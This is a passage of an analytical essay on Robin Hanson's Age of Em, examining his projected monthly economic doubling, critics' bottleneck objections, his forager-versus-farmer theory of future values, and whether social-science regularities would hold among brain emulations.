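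Governments could share out the gains. Korinek suggests giving displaced workers a small part of the extra output, and Trammell suggests using a broad tax to buy shares for everyone. Imas prefers shares to a regular government payment, because people who depend on a payment also depend on whoever is in power. Shares protect people only if property stays secure, and whether it would in a world where ems vastly outnumber humans is a separate question.

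In 1994, Hanson also proposed taxing uploads and their copies and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He thought this was much better than banning copying, because total wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. But he noted in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

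## Growth rates projected from foraging, farming and industry

Hanson's em economy doubles every month, growing roughly 200 times as fast as today's. Much else in his scenario depends on this figure, including how fast a typical em runs and how soon the era ends. He supports it with two separate arguments. One projects the next growth rate from those of past eras, and the other starts from how long factories take to make more factories.

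### Two million years of output

The first argument comes from Hanson's 1998 paper on long-term growth. Hanson took most of his figures for world product, the value of everything people produce, from the economic historian Brad De Long. For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long had relied on forty-year-old guesses from a single source, so Hanson replaced these with two newer population estimates that fit the genetic evidence. This gave him 54 data points from two million BC to the present. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

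Hanson then looked for a few growth modes that together would reproduce the series. In his preferred version, an old economy of size *x* and a new one of size *y* each grow at their own steady rate, and total output is *x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ, raised to the power 1/*a*. If *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two economies. A higher *a* makes the switch between them sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. The best fit has an *a* of 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with hunters for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming.

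| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

The first row shows growth in the size of the largest animal brains, not economic growth. Hanson included it because an economy required an animal with hands and a human-sized brain, and the largest brains had been doubling at a fairly steady rate until such an animal evolved.

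The 6.3-year doubling time in the last row is surprising, because the whole world economy has never grown that fast. It was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explains that the change from farming to industry is so gradual that the economy was still in the middle of it. Growth should therefore have kept speeding up after 2000. By a rough calculation from his formula, output should have doubled again in about 13 years, but it took until 2019. The midpoint of the change may come later than 2020. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, his fit put the midpoint at about 2060, which would imply a doubling in about 17 years.

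### From three eras to a doubling time of weeks

Hanson assumes that the next jump in growth will resemble the earlier ones. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, is about 144 times shorter than farming's 909 years. If the next jump shortens the doubling time by the same factor, the new doubling time would be 2.3 weeks. It would be 1.3 weeks if the jump matches the one from hunting to farming, and somewhere in between if it matches the one from brain growth to hunting.

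Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". It loses that precision if the industrial doubling time changes, because the calculation uses that number twice, as the starting point and to determine the size of the last jump. The projected doubling time is industry's doubling time squared, divided by farming's, so doubling industry's figure quadruples the result.

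| What changes | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Nothing (industry 6.3 years, farming 909 years) | 2.3 weeks |
| Farming doubles every 860 years | 2.4 weeks |
| The jump matches the one from hunting to farming | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry doubles every 15 years | 13 weeks |
| Industry doubles every 19 years, as output did from 2000 to 2019 | 21 weeks |

Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds four exponential modes. It matches the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, and its industrial doubling time is 15 years. But it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, which doubles every 58 years and has no obvious meaning. The jumps into and out of this mode are small, and if the next jump were as small as the last one, the economy would double every four years. So two models that fit the past about equally well allow the next doubling time to be anywhere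 from just over a week to four years.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson starts from a 15-year doubling time, applies a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and concludes that the economy would double in a week to a month. Those inputs give 3 to 13 weeks. A week to a month is about right only with the 6.3-year doubling time his earlier paper used. The book gives the same range as the article, and he calls the method "only a weak clue".

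The timing of the next jump in growth is even harder to project. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so by that standard the jump is already late. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the jump would come around 2075.

### How fast factories can copy themselves

The second argument uses current manufacturing speeds instead of history. Hanson estimates that factories today can make their own mass in machines in about one to three months. Bet On It quotes his example of a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in about three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if the other half took ten times as long.

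New factories need human workers, whose numbers grow slowly, and this keeps today's economy from doubling every few months. Em factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Hanson considers this the main reason an em economy would grow so fast. He thinks fast minds alone would add little, because two ems do as much work as one running twice as fast, at about the same cost.

Hanson used a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book, based on two estimates that overlap around that figure. With a 15-year doubling time for industry, the historical method gives 3 to 13 weeks, which matches the factory estimate quite well. But both ranges are wide and Hanson picked a figure near the fast end, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

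A more serious problem is that factories need more than machines. If machine shops doubled every month for a year, there would be 4,096 times as many, and most would stand idle unless the supply of steel, electricity and computer chips had grown as much. An economy can sustain a growth rate only if everything it needs grows at that rate. The printer example leaves out the plastic and power that somebody else has to supply.

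Damon Binder does this calculation for the whole supply chain in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. He finds that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. That is much faster than any large economy has ever grown, but twelve times slower than the book's figure. It is fairly close to Hanson's own 1998 model of growth with machine workers, in which the economy doubled every 18 months.

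An economy would probably need better manufacturing technology as well as ems to double every month. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages: AI systems first direct human workers, then run robot factories, and finally build things with very small machines (nanotechnology). The report expects physical labour to double in days or weeks only in the third stage. Ems might invent such machines, but Hanson's focal assumption does not include them.

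Binder's figure is also a calculation of what is physically possible. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about it. The person who shared the interview on an online forum thought the analysis showed that such growth was possible but gave very little idea of how likely it was. For example, owners would have to reinvest most of what their factories made, when they might prefer to spend it.

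### An era of a year or two

Past eras lasted roughly 7 to 10 doublings of output, or 16 if brain growth counts. At one doubling a month, the em era would therefore last 7 to 16 months, which Hanson rounds to a year or two. The economy would grow about a thousandfold in 10 doublings and about a millionfold in 20.

Growth of this kind would also soon reach physical limits. A reader of *Caplan on Age of Em* calculated that if industrial production doubled every month, it would take about two years to surround the sun with solar cells a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Hanson argued that even if the economy doubled only every two years in the next growth mode, and that mode lasted for 20 doublings, it would be over in 40 years. He expected the economy to reach fundamental limits at most a few decades later.

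An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a two-year era as two thousand years, roughly the time since the Roman Empire. That leaves room for many careers, fashions and wars. Hanson thinks he can say little about what comes next because even a stable society would change a great deal over that much experienced time.

Caplan uses the same difference in speed to argue against Hanson's hope that ems would leave humans their wealth. He assumes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it, and calculates that the chance in one human year is about 40 percent. That figure requires about 100 generations, but a year contains only about 40, because a 25-year generation of kilo-ems takes about nine calendar days. The chance is therefore closer to 18 percent. Over a two-year era it is 33 percent, which is still far too high for anyone relying on that wealth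 for retirement.

If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, the era would last between 7 and 16 years. An em could fit a century-long career into one doubling by running at 100 times human speed instead of about 1,000. Ems at that speed could talk comfortably across 150 kilometres instead of 15, so they would have less reason to crowd into a few cities.

### One curve or several modes?

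The historical argument rests on only two jumps in economic growth, or three counting the one from brain growth to hunting. Even if the next jump comes from the same distribution as the other two, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. So there is only a one in three chance that it falls between them and gives a doubling time in Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. With three earlier jumps, the chance rises to one in two. Hanson accepts that the evidence is thin, and in a later version of the paper he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, though by then he expected a doubling time of days. He argues that it would be foolish to ignore the few patterns we have.

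The oldest figures are also partly constructed. De Long's 1998 paper, available online as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), multiplies population estimates by income estimates that mostly assume a Malthusian world. For most of history, then, growth in "output" is little more than population growth. De Long found that population estimates agree closely except around 5000 BC, where one source differs from the rest by a factor of about eight. Hanson's farming mode takes over at almost exactly that time, and an eightfold difference equals three of the farming era's seven or eight doublings.

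Errors in the earlier data affect the projections much less than the uncertainty about the last few decades, which changed the answer from 2 weeks to 21. Hanson's hunting era begins with about 10,000 people and ends with about 4 million, which is 8.6 doublings in two million years. If it began with 100,000 people instead, the doubling time would rise from about 230,000 years to 375,000, and the projection based on the jump from hunting to farming would fall from 1.3 weeks to 0.8.

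Another objection is that there may be no separate modes. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used population figures going back a million years to support an explanation of why growth speeds up. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea, so a larger population improves its technology faster and can then grow further. Growth would then accelerate smoothly, and the farming and industrial revolutions would be bumps on a single curve.

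*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits such a curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In the curve's simplest form, the growth rate is a constant multiplied by *y*ᴮ, where *y* is output. Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time output doubles. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 14 and the one after that 9, and infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years. In Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks such as epidemics, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

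Output cannot become infinite. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used a similar curve to predict an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman reads his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

Hanson had also tried a smooth curve, but its average error was 10 percent, against less than 2 percent for his modes, and it reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours the modes too much, because they had eight adjustable numbers and the curve had three. Roodman's version also allows for bad luck, and most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range it predicts. But smooth acceleration doesn't explain why income per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Roodman replies on the website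 of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that the current one might too.

The data are too poor to settle the question, but the answer matters a great deal to Hanson's method because he describes the em economy after it has reached a steady pattern. On Roodman's curve, growth keeps accelerating. An economy that reached a one-month doubling time would double again in about three weeks and, unless it hit some limit first, grow to infinity within about three months. It would pass through that growth rate only momentarily, so there would be no em era to describe.

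*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) raises the opposite doubt, with strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity grows by similar amounts each year rather than compounding. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. That would undermine the idea that each era has its own steady exponential rate. It would weaken the factory argument less, because the em economy would grow mainly by making more workers and machines, and only partly by making each of them more productive.

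### Signs of a new mode

Hanson suggested looking for a new growth mode before it arrives. The old economy should already contain a sector that is too small to affect the total but is growing at about the rate the whole economy will later reach. He noticed, for example, that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy still took a century to double.

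AI is now an obvious candidate for the next era of growth. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US output of AI services, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate output doubles in less than 12 weeks, which is within the range that Hanson's method gives for the next era. The growth reflects more data centres, better chips and more efficient software. Computing capacity alone doubled in under eight months, and spending doubled in under ten months.

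But Hanson also warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down when they become limited by the size of the economy around them. If a country spent 1 percent of its income on AI computing and increased that spending by 140 percent a year, within six years it would be spending more than its entire present income. Either the growth in spending has to slow, or the rest of the economy has to start growing much faster.

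Most of the rest of the economy is physical, and the evidence there is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, factories would be making a billion a year eight years later. But humanoid robots are starting from almost nothing. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was doubling only every eight years.

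### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan considers monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. On Econlib (2016), he predicts that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone could stop new factories, land and minerals could run short, and if ems were bad at any essential task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate.

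Hanson replied that one could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He also doubted that governments would keep such obstacles in place when removing them might let a single city or nation dominate the world.

Caplan answered in another Econlib post (2016) that monthly doubling requires people to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. This is a good reply. By Hanson's own account, the change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries, which gave people generations to rewrite laws and find new mines. But in his illustration of the next transition, it takes the economy less than six years to go from a barely noticeable acceleration to more growth than in all earlier history.

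Caplan is less convincing about the odds. He puts the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million at most, even if ems arrive, because almost all fantastic claims are false, and he expects at least 95 percent of economists who study growth to agree with him. From that starting point, Hanson would need evidence a million times more likely if he were right than if he were wrong to reach even odds. But the starting point depends on which other claims one groups with Hanson's. Most predictions of miraculous growth have been wrong, but technologies that let people mass-produce the economy's scarcest input are a much smaller group. That group arguably includes farming, which let people produce food they previously had to find.

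Caplan also treats yearly and monthly doubling as almost equally absurd, but the newer work gives a reason to separate them. If Binder is right, known technology could double output in about a year once machines did all the work, so Caplan needs to name a bottleneck that would prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked for one in the comments, and nobody there named one. The supply chain would, however, prevent output from doubling every month.

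Ems would remove some obstacles faster than others. A planning inquiry that takes two years today would take under 18 hours if all the officials, lawyers and objectors were kilo-ems, but the concrete for the building would harden no faster than it does now.

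## Forager and farmer values as a guide to future values

Hanson also uses the eras of foraging, farming and industry to predict what ems would admire, forbid and believe. Each era had typical attitudes, or era values. He expects ems to resemble farmers more than people in rich countries do today.

### The argument in steps

Foragers live by hunting and gathering. In *Two Types of People*, a 2010 blog post collected in *Our Past*, Hanson describes them as keen on sharing, hostile to bragging and inequality, and fond of long discussions in which everyone has a say. They move often, are relaxed about sex, and spend much of their time on music, dance and stories. Hanson thinks these attitudes still come naturally to us because humans lived this way for so long.

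Farming required nearly the opposite. Farmers had to do long hours of dull work, stay in one place, and save seed even when they were hungry. In another post, *Forager, Farmer Morals*, Hanson lists laziness, fancy food and drugs among the things farmers considered sins, because habits that made sense for a forager could ruin a farm. He thinks farming societies kept people from returning to forager habits by teaching honour, shame, obedience and belief in gods who punished wrongdoers.

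Wealth weakened these pressures. A poor family may starve if the neighbours refuse to help after a scandal, while a rich family can move to another town. Industry made whole countries rich in about two centuries, far too short a time for instincts to evolve. So, Hanson argues, people have drifted back towards forager attitudes, with more divorce, fewer children and more concern about equality.

Ems would be poor again and would compete hard, so Hanson expects the drift toward forager values to reverse. In *Forage vs Farm Future* (Hanson, 2010), he adds that farming cultures are the better model for em culture because they got people to do unnatural things fairly quickly. An em economy could reuse their methods, such as religion, politeness and self-control. Religious ems, for example, might more easily accept being deleted when a more efficient version of them appears.

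Hanson allows some exceptions. People in rich countries have not become forager-like at school or at work, where they accept ranking and orders all day. He says industry could not have made them rich otherwise. He also thinks ems could keep the farmers' stoicism but drop their sexual monogamy. Farmers who left land to their sons wanted to be sure the boys were really theirs, but ems reproduce by copying. In a passage of the book that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson adds that ems might suppress sexual desire, perhaps with a mental on/off switch, because sex takes time and attention.

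The theory therefore leaves open whether ems would be freer about sex than farmers or less interested in it than anyone has ever been. Monogamy is also a doubtful example of a general farmer trait. *Farmers, foragers, and us*, a response to Hanson's posts, repeats the common observation that most societies have idealised households with several wives, though most men in those societies never had more than one wife.

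Both exceptions have sensible reasons, but those reasons come from what the economy needs and have little to do with the era. To predict an em attitude, Hanson first has to judge whether it would help ems compete. The history of farming mainly suggests which attitudes to consider.

### The dreamtime

Hanson calls the present era the "dreamtime" because he thinks people now act on false beliefs and impractical values to an unusual degree. He means their behaviour is badly adapted in the biological sense, doing little to help them survive and leave descendants. A subsistence farmer who was wrong about when to sow could lose the farm, but an office worker today can be wealthy enough to believe in astrology and still retire comfortably.

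Hanson expects our distant descendants to live closer to subsistence, as our distant ancestors did, and to find present attitudes strange. If so, today's values are a poor guide to later ones, however firmly people hold them. The best evidence that modern behaviour is badly adapted is that rich people have so few children, but they aren't necessarily deluded, since someone who would rather have one child and a career may understand perfectly well that this means fewer descendants.

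### Morris and the energy theory

In 1982, the archaeologist Ian Morris was outside a dig house in the Greek village of Assiros when an old man rode past on a donkey. His wife walked beside him, carrying a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey.

Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, published in 2015, tries to explain both the answer and his own surprise at it. He argues that the way a society gets its energy determines how it can organise itself, and that this in turn determines its values. Farming needs many workers and a complicated division of labour, so farming societies that accepted hierarchy did better than those that didn't, and their values spread. He limits the argument to two subjects, hierarchy and violence:

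| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Mostly reject it | Accept it | Mostly reject it |
| Violence | Fairly tolerant | Less tolerant | Very intolerant |

The first row fits Hanson's idea of a return to foraging, but the second doesn't. If wealth lets people return to forager habits, they should have become more willing to settle quarrels by force, but by Morris's account they have become much less willing. Hanson avoids this problem only because he describes foragers differently from Morris, as banning violence within their own bands.

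The two also disagree about how values change. In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, a review of the book, Hanson accepts that foragers and farmers adapted to their circumstances because they were poor and groups with unhelpful customs kept dying out. But the industrial era has lasted fewer than a dozen generations, and most people in it have been too rich for such selection to have much effect. Research using the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries over several decades, suggests that the same people change their minds as they get richer. Hanson concludes that human values have always been conditional on wealth, so they can change without one population replacing another.

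One of Morris's own stories fits this better than it fits selection. As a graduate student he travelled to Kenya, determined not to employ underpaid local staff as colonial anthropologists had. But he and his companion couldn't cope, so they hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris concluded that life in a farming society had forced him to accept its hierarchy, yet no group had died out or replaced another. In a review titled *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Pitetti (2017) doubts that Morris's values changed at all. Pitetti argues that Kenya and England belong to one world economy, so Morris had already relied on poorly paid foreign labour at home, where he couldn't see it.

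For ems, the two mechanisms would work at different speeds. If values depend on wealth, ems could start thinking like farmers as soon as their wages fell. If values depend on selection, the change would take time and require many competing groups. Hanson expects both to operate and points out that fast minds would fit many generations into a short period. Kilo-ems would go through about 80 generations in two calendar years, compared with a few hundred in the whole farming era.

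### Does wealth change values?

Morris tested his theory by comparing countries' scores on a scale from traditional to secular values with the share of their economies outside farming. The two rise together, but the share outside farming accounts for only 24 percent of the variation in scores.

Bisin (2017) found even this pattern hard to interpret in *The Evolution of Value Systems*. It comes mostly from a few countries with traditional values where farming is still more than a fifth of the economy. Among industrial countries, values vary widely and have little or no relation to the size of the farming sector. The influence could also run the other way, since a culture that respects work, saving and invention may industrialise sooner. If industrial societies can have such different values, em societies probably could too.

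Hanson's own evidence is somewhat better because it follows countries over time. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) quotes him as saying that one of the two main ways national values differ correlates strongly with wealth, and that countries move in the same direction as they get richer. A fixed national difference, such as climate, is therefore less likely to explain the pattern. But schooling and city life usually increase with wealth, and either could be the real cause.

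Caplan objected on Bet On It that income has almost no correlation with conservatism. He wrote that rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had just cited studies comparing the culture and wealth of nations, and had explained at some length what kind of conservatism he meant.

That answers the complaint about the word, but two problems remain. First, foragers shared their food and wanted others to share too, so if rich people are less willing to redistribute money, they have not returned to an important forager value. Second, the studies Hanson cites compare nations, while his explanation is about individuals who no longer fear hunger. Rich people today mostly live in rich countries, so the effects of personal and national wealth are hard to separate. The em economy, however,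 would be enormously rich while the typical em was poor, so ems might keep their forager values if attitudes depend on how safe and prosperous the whole society seems.

Hanson has recently tried a test that covers more history. For *Staying Like Foragers* (Hanson, 2026), he asked three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to judge whether each change was towards forager or farmer attitudes. These are the averages, leaving out changes that the models could not classify:

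| Period | Changes towards forager attitudes |
|---|---|
| 1400–1726 | 37% |
| 1726–1826 | 59% |
| 1826–1926 | 65% |
| 1926–2026 | 89% |

Hanson's theory predicts the reversal after 1726. But the same models chose the changes and scored them, and they may have treated "forager" as another word for "modern". Wealth alone also doesn't explain why the share rose from 65 percent in one century to 89 percent in the next, because income per person in the United States grew about fivefold in both. Hanson adds other causes for the recent period, including wider travel and trade, more education, and schools that put young people together and let them form their own culture.

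### Poverty, danger or the plough?

Hanson's view that foragers lived as equals comes largely from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that the weaker members of a band joined forces to stop anyone who tried to dominate. *Forager Facts* (Youngberg and Hanson, 2023) uses a database of anthropological studies to summarise how our forager ancestors probably lived. That evidence comes from foragers whom outsiders met and described, and they may not be typical of those who lived before farming.

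There are also well-known exceptions, such as the fishing peoples of North America's north-west coast. They grew almost no food but lived in permanent villages with hereditary nobles and slaves. Salmon arrived in huge numbers at places that a family could own, and people could dry and store the catch. These societies were rich by forager standards, and they had become less equal. This suggests that hierarchy depends less on farming or poverty than on whether a few people can control what everyone needs. The owners of computer hardware could have that control in an em economy, so there is reason to expect hierarchy among ems even if Hanson's theory of values is wrong.

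Farming societies also varied a great deal. In a reply printed in Morris's book, the classicist Richard Seaford argued that classical Athens was too important an exception to set aside. Morris treats trading cities such as Athens and Venice as farming societies that imported extra energy. In *Fueling Value Change*, Ranalli (2016) thinks trade itself is the better explanation, because a society of merchants rewards initiative, lets people rise in status, and needs laws its citizens can rely on. He also complains that Morris leaves out herders, who valued toughness, loyalty and honour, and often conquered and ruled farmers. The warriors who ruled such societies liked violence far more than the farmers did.

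Hanson prefers to explain these cases by wealth. Another post in *Our Past* describes Rome as semi-forager. In the fifth century BC, Roman fathers had absolute authority over their families, but by the first century BC Romans were rich, enjoyed the arts and had given women more freedom. Yet rich Romans also owned enormous numbers of slaves, so wealth had made them forager-like only in some respects.

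The kind of farming also mattered. *Why are the Danes so Individualistic?* describes the economist Ester Boserup's argument that ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe, so in plough societies men worked the fields and women specialised in work at home. Bisin cites later research connecting the plough with attitudes to women. He also contrasts two kinds of farming in Cuba that organised work differently. The sugar regions, with their slave plantations, had an authoritarian culture, while the tobacco farms had a liberal one.

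The kind of work ems do may predict their values better than how poor they are. Most would have office jobs in a competitive market, a setting more like a trading city than a farm. But Ranalli's merchants were free-thinking partly because a clever person could rise, whereas copies of a few very able people would already hold most of the good em jobs.

Fear is the weakest part of Hanson's case for farmer-like ems. *Fear Made Farmers*, also from 2010, cites more than 175 psychology experiments, which broadly found that people reminded of death clung more tightly to their own culture's rules. But a brief reminder in a laboratory is very different from a lifetime of hunger, and em poverty would involve neither hunger nor disease. Hanson also expects many ems to face the end of a short-lived copy calmly, since other copies carry on, so it is hard to see how the threat of death could keep them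 obedient. His argument from competition doesn't need fear, because clans with more self-control could win more work.

### Adaptation or moral progress?

Many people see the spread of equality and tolerance as moral progress. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, also treat it as evidence that people are gradually discovering moral truths. Morris and Hanson think societies have the values that suit their circumstances.

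*Contra Huemer On Morals* illustrates this with clothes. Before the Industrial Revolution only the rich could afford ornate clothing, so wearing it showed status. Once the middle classes could afford it too, the rich began to dress plainly. Plain clothes became fashionable because of growing wealth, not because anyone had discovered that they were objectively correct. One speaker in the dialogue suggests that modern morality became fashionable for the same reason.

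Morris concludes that philosophers who look for one perfect system of values for all societies may be wasting their time. Ranalli objects that this confuses the society most likely to survive with the society one would want to live in. Ancient Rome lasted for centuries, but that didn't make it a good place to live for its slaves. Someone who had to live in a farming society might reasonably prefer to live among the Essenes, a small Jewish sect that was more equal.

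Ranalli is right that explaining why people hold a belief does not show whether it is true. Even if opposition to slavery may have spread because industry no longer needed slaves, slavery may still be wrong. But the history weakens Huemer's argument. If values change whenever incomes do, agreement among rich societies is poor evidence of a moral discovery, and a return to farmer values among ems would be equally poor evidence that farmers were right.

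### Judging descendants by their values or ours

In his book, Hanson accepts that readers who want to prevent the em era may be true to their core values. But he asks them first to see the era as its typical residents would, and to consider what those residents enjoy and take pride in and what they would criticise about the present.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, agrees that traditional ancestors would be horrified by the present. He admits that if happiness is all that matters, it is hard to argue against a world of people who love working eighteen hours a day. But *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment, and most readers think something is missing from it. Alexander knows his values are provincial and arbitrary, and wants to defend them anyway. He is especially annoyed by people who approve of all future values in advance. He suspects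 they are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own, and would be outraged by a future that had legalised rape.

In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson places Alexander on the forager side and says he values leisure so highly that he can't see the worth of people absorbed in their work. Hanson finds this ironic, since Alexander has a demanding full-time job and writes long essays in the evenings. Hanson adds that most people society admires are workaholics.

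This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a life of work is worthless, but not to Alexander's more general point, because knowing that a value came from foragers gives no reason to abandon it. The residents' viewpoint is also less independent than it sounds, because employers would mostly copy people who liked the life. If ems said they enjoyed their work, that would be excellent evidence that they were happy, but they could still have lost something that they no longer had the desire to miss.

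### Cultural drift

In 2010, Hanson treated the return to forager attitudes as a pleasant luxury that would last until competition grew fierce again. He now considers it dangerous. He calls the problem cultural drift, meaning that a society's basic values keep changing while selection is too weak to remove the harmful changes. Firms that adopt bad methods still go bankrupt, but a whole civilisation can adopt a harmful attitude to marriage or children and not feel the effects for generations. Hanson acknowledges that when he first described the dreamtime, he noticed the weak selection but not how quickly values were changing within the era. He also hadn't thought much about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour could be.

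In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson also blames the habits of forager-like elites. Forager bands survived by watching for any member who might become too powerful, and he thinks today's educated people watch companies and new technologies the same way. He believes they have consistently regulated them far too much, including nuclear power, genetic engineering and AI. He expects the present civilisation to fall and be replaced by much less forager-like societies, perhaps built by descendants of the Amish and the Haredim, religious groups with large families.

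This changes the em forecast, because farmer-like values could return through high birth rates, without any ems, and a declining civilisation might never build ems. It also makes the direction of change harder to predict. If youth movements can quickly alter a society's basic values, those values might not settle at the forager end of the scale, or anywhere on it.

Hanson's advice has also changed. In the book, he asked readers to take their descendants' values seriously before resisting them. He now asks people to change their own values, by showing "far more respect for adaptiveness" and by using markets to judge what policies would do. Someone who shares Alexander's view could accept Hanson's whole account of cultural drift and still refuse to change their values if they considered the surviving values worse.

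## Whether social regularities hold in radically different societies

Hanson's forecast that ems would think like farmers depends on patterns from human history, as does most of his method. Musgrave calls this a big wager that much of social science is as universal as physics, so that commodity markets would work the same way in ancient Babylon and *Star Trek*'s Klingon Empire. Nobody can test that on ems yet, but researchers have tested economic theories on several human societies very unlike modern ones.

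### Why some claims should travel better than others

Some of Hanson's claims should hold in almost any society. Someone has to pay the rent on an em's hardware, whether the em from its wages, its clan or an owner, just as someone had to provide a Babylonian's bread. Selection arguments are nearly as general. If some ems copy themselves more often than others, and their copies share that tendency, it will become more common given enough time. But we can't tell from this argument in advance which traits will spread. Musgrave suggests that a single predatory em able to copy itself could upset a society of peaceful ones.

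Equilibrium arguments hold only under certain conditions. For example, em wages fall to near subsistence only if anyone can add new workers to the market and governments don't stop them. On Econlib, Caplan complains that Hanson applies standard growth theory "mechanically" to a situation it was never designed to handle. Listing the theory's conditions and checking which would fail among ems would settle such a complaint.

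Correlations measured in particular populations are the least likely to hold in very different societies. Even working hours have changed a great deal within two centuries. Hanson says in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs between about 1820 and 1850.

Hanson and Caplan disagree about one such correlation, between punishment and work. Hanson says that research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical labour, so em employers would rarely use them. Caplan replies that this research studied workers who were free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. This is only one case, and fear may not have been their main motive. But Caplan is right about the sample, because we can learn little from workers who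 are free to quit about how captive workers would respond to threats.

### Polanyi's followers and their opponents

For about two decades from the late 1950s, anthropologists argued over whether standard economics applies outside modern market societies. Substantivists, who followed the economic historian Karl Polanyi, thought it did not. As MapAspects' *Substantive approaches* summarises their view, economic life is embedded in a society's other institutions, so theories built on Western ideas of the rational individual don't fit elsewhere. Their opponents, the formalists, thought that people everywhere make choices between scarce options that economists can model. For example, if a villager gave away a harvest of yams, a substantivist would explain the gift as a duty to kin, and a formalist would explain it as a choice to give up yams in exchange for prestige.

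Formalists usually met a counterexample by adding the local conditions to their model. Elardo and Campbell (2006), in *Choice and the Substantivist/Formalist Debate*, argue that the mathematics of the standard model does not allow this, and that a model altered enough to satisfy the substantivists would no longer be neoclassical. A simpler problem is that if prestige, duty and fear of gossip can all count as a return for a gift, the model fits any gift, so it cannot predict which gifts people will give.

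The two schools faded in the 1970s, but archaeologists have since found evidence that bears on the dispute. Ialongo and Lago (2024), in *Consumption patterns in prehistoric Europe are consistent with modern economic behaviour*, studied 23,711 metal objects from across Europe and treated the broken fragments as money. From about 1500 BC, the weights of these fragments follow a log-normal distribution, with many small pieces and a few much larger ones, as everyday spending does today. In simulations, random behaviour could not produce this pattern, and modern economic behaviour fitted it best. Lago told the University of Göttingen that "Western" and supposedly "primitive" cultures may differ less than people think. However, substantivists claimed that custom, not chance, governed spending, and customary payments might also include many small sums and a few large ones.

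The substantivist objection matters most for Hanson's starting assumption that markets are competitive. If clan elders shared out hardware by custom, there might be no em wage to predict. Hanson's estimates of what the hardware costs to build and cool would still hold, but he could no longer infer wages from them.

### Bargaining in 15 small-scale societies

In 2001, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues directly tested how far economic behaviour varies (*In Search of Homo Economicus*). Earlier experimenters had nearly always used university students, but this team recruited foragers, herders and small farmers from 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries.

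The main experiment was the ultimatum game. One player receives a sum of money, here worth a day or two's wages, and offers part of it to a second, usually anonymous, player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a selfish first player who knew this would offer as little as possible.

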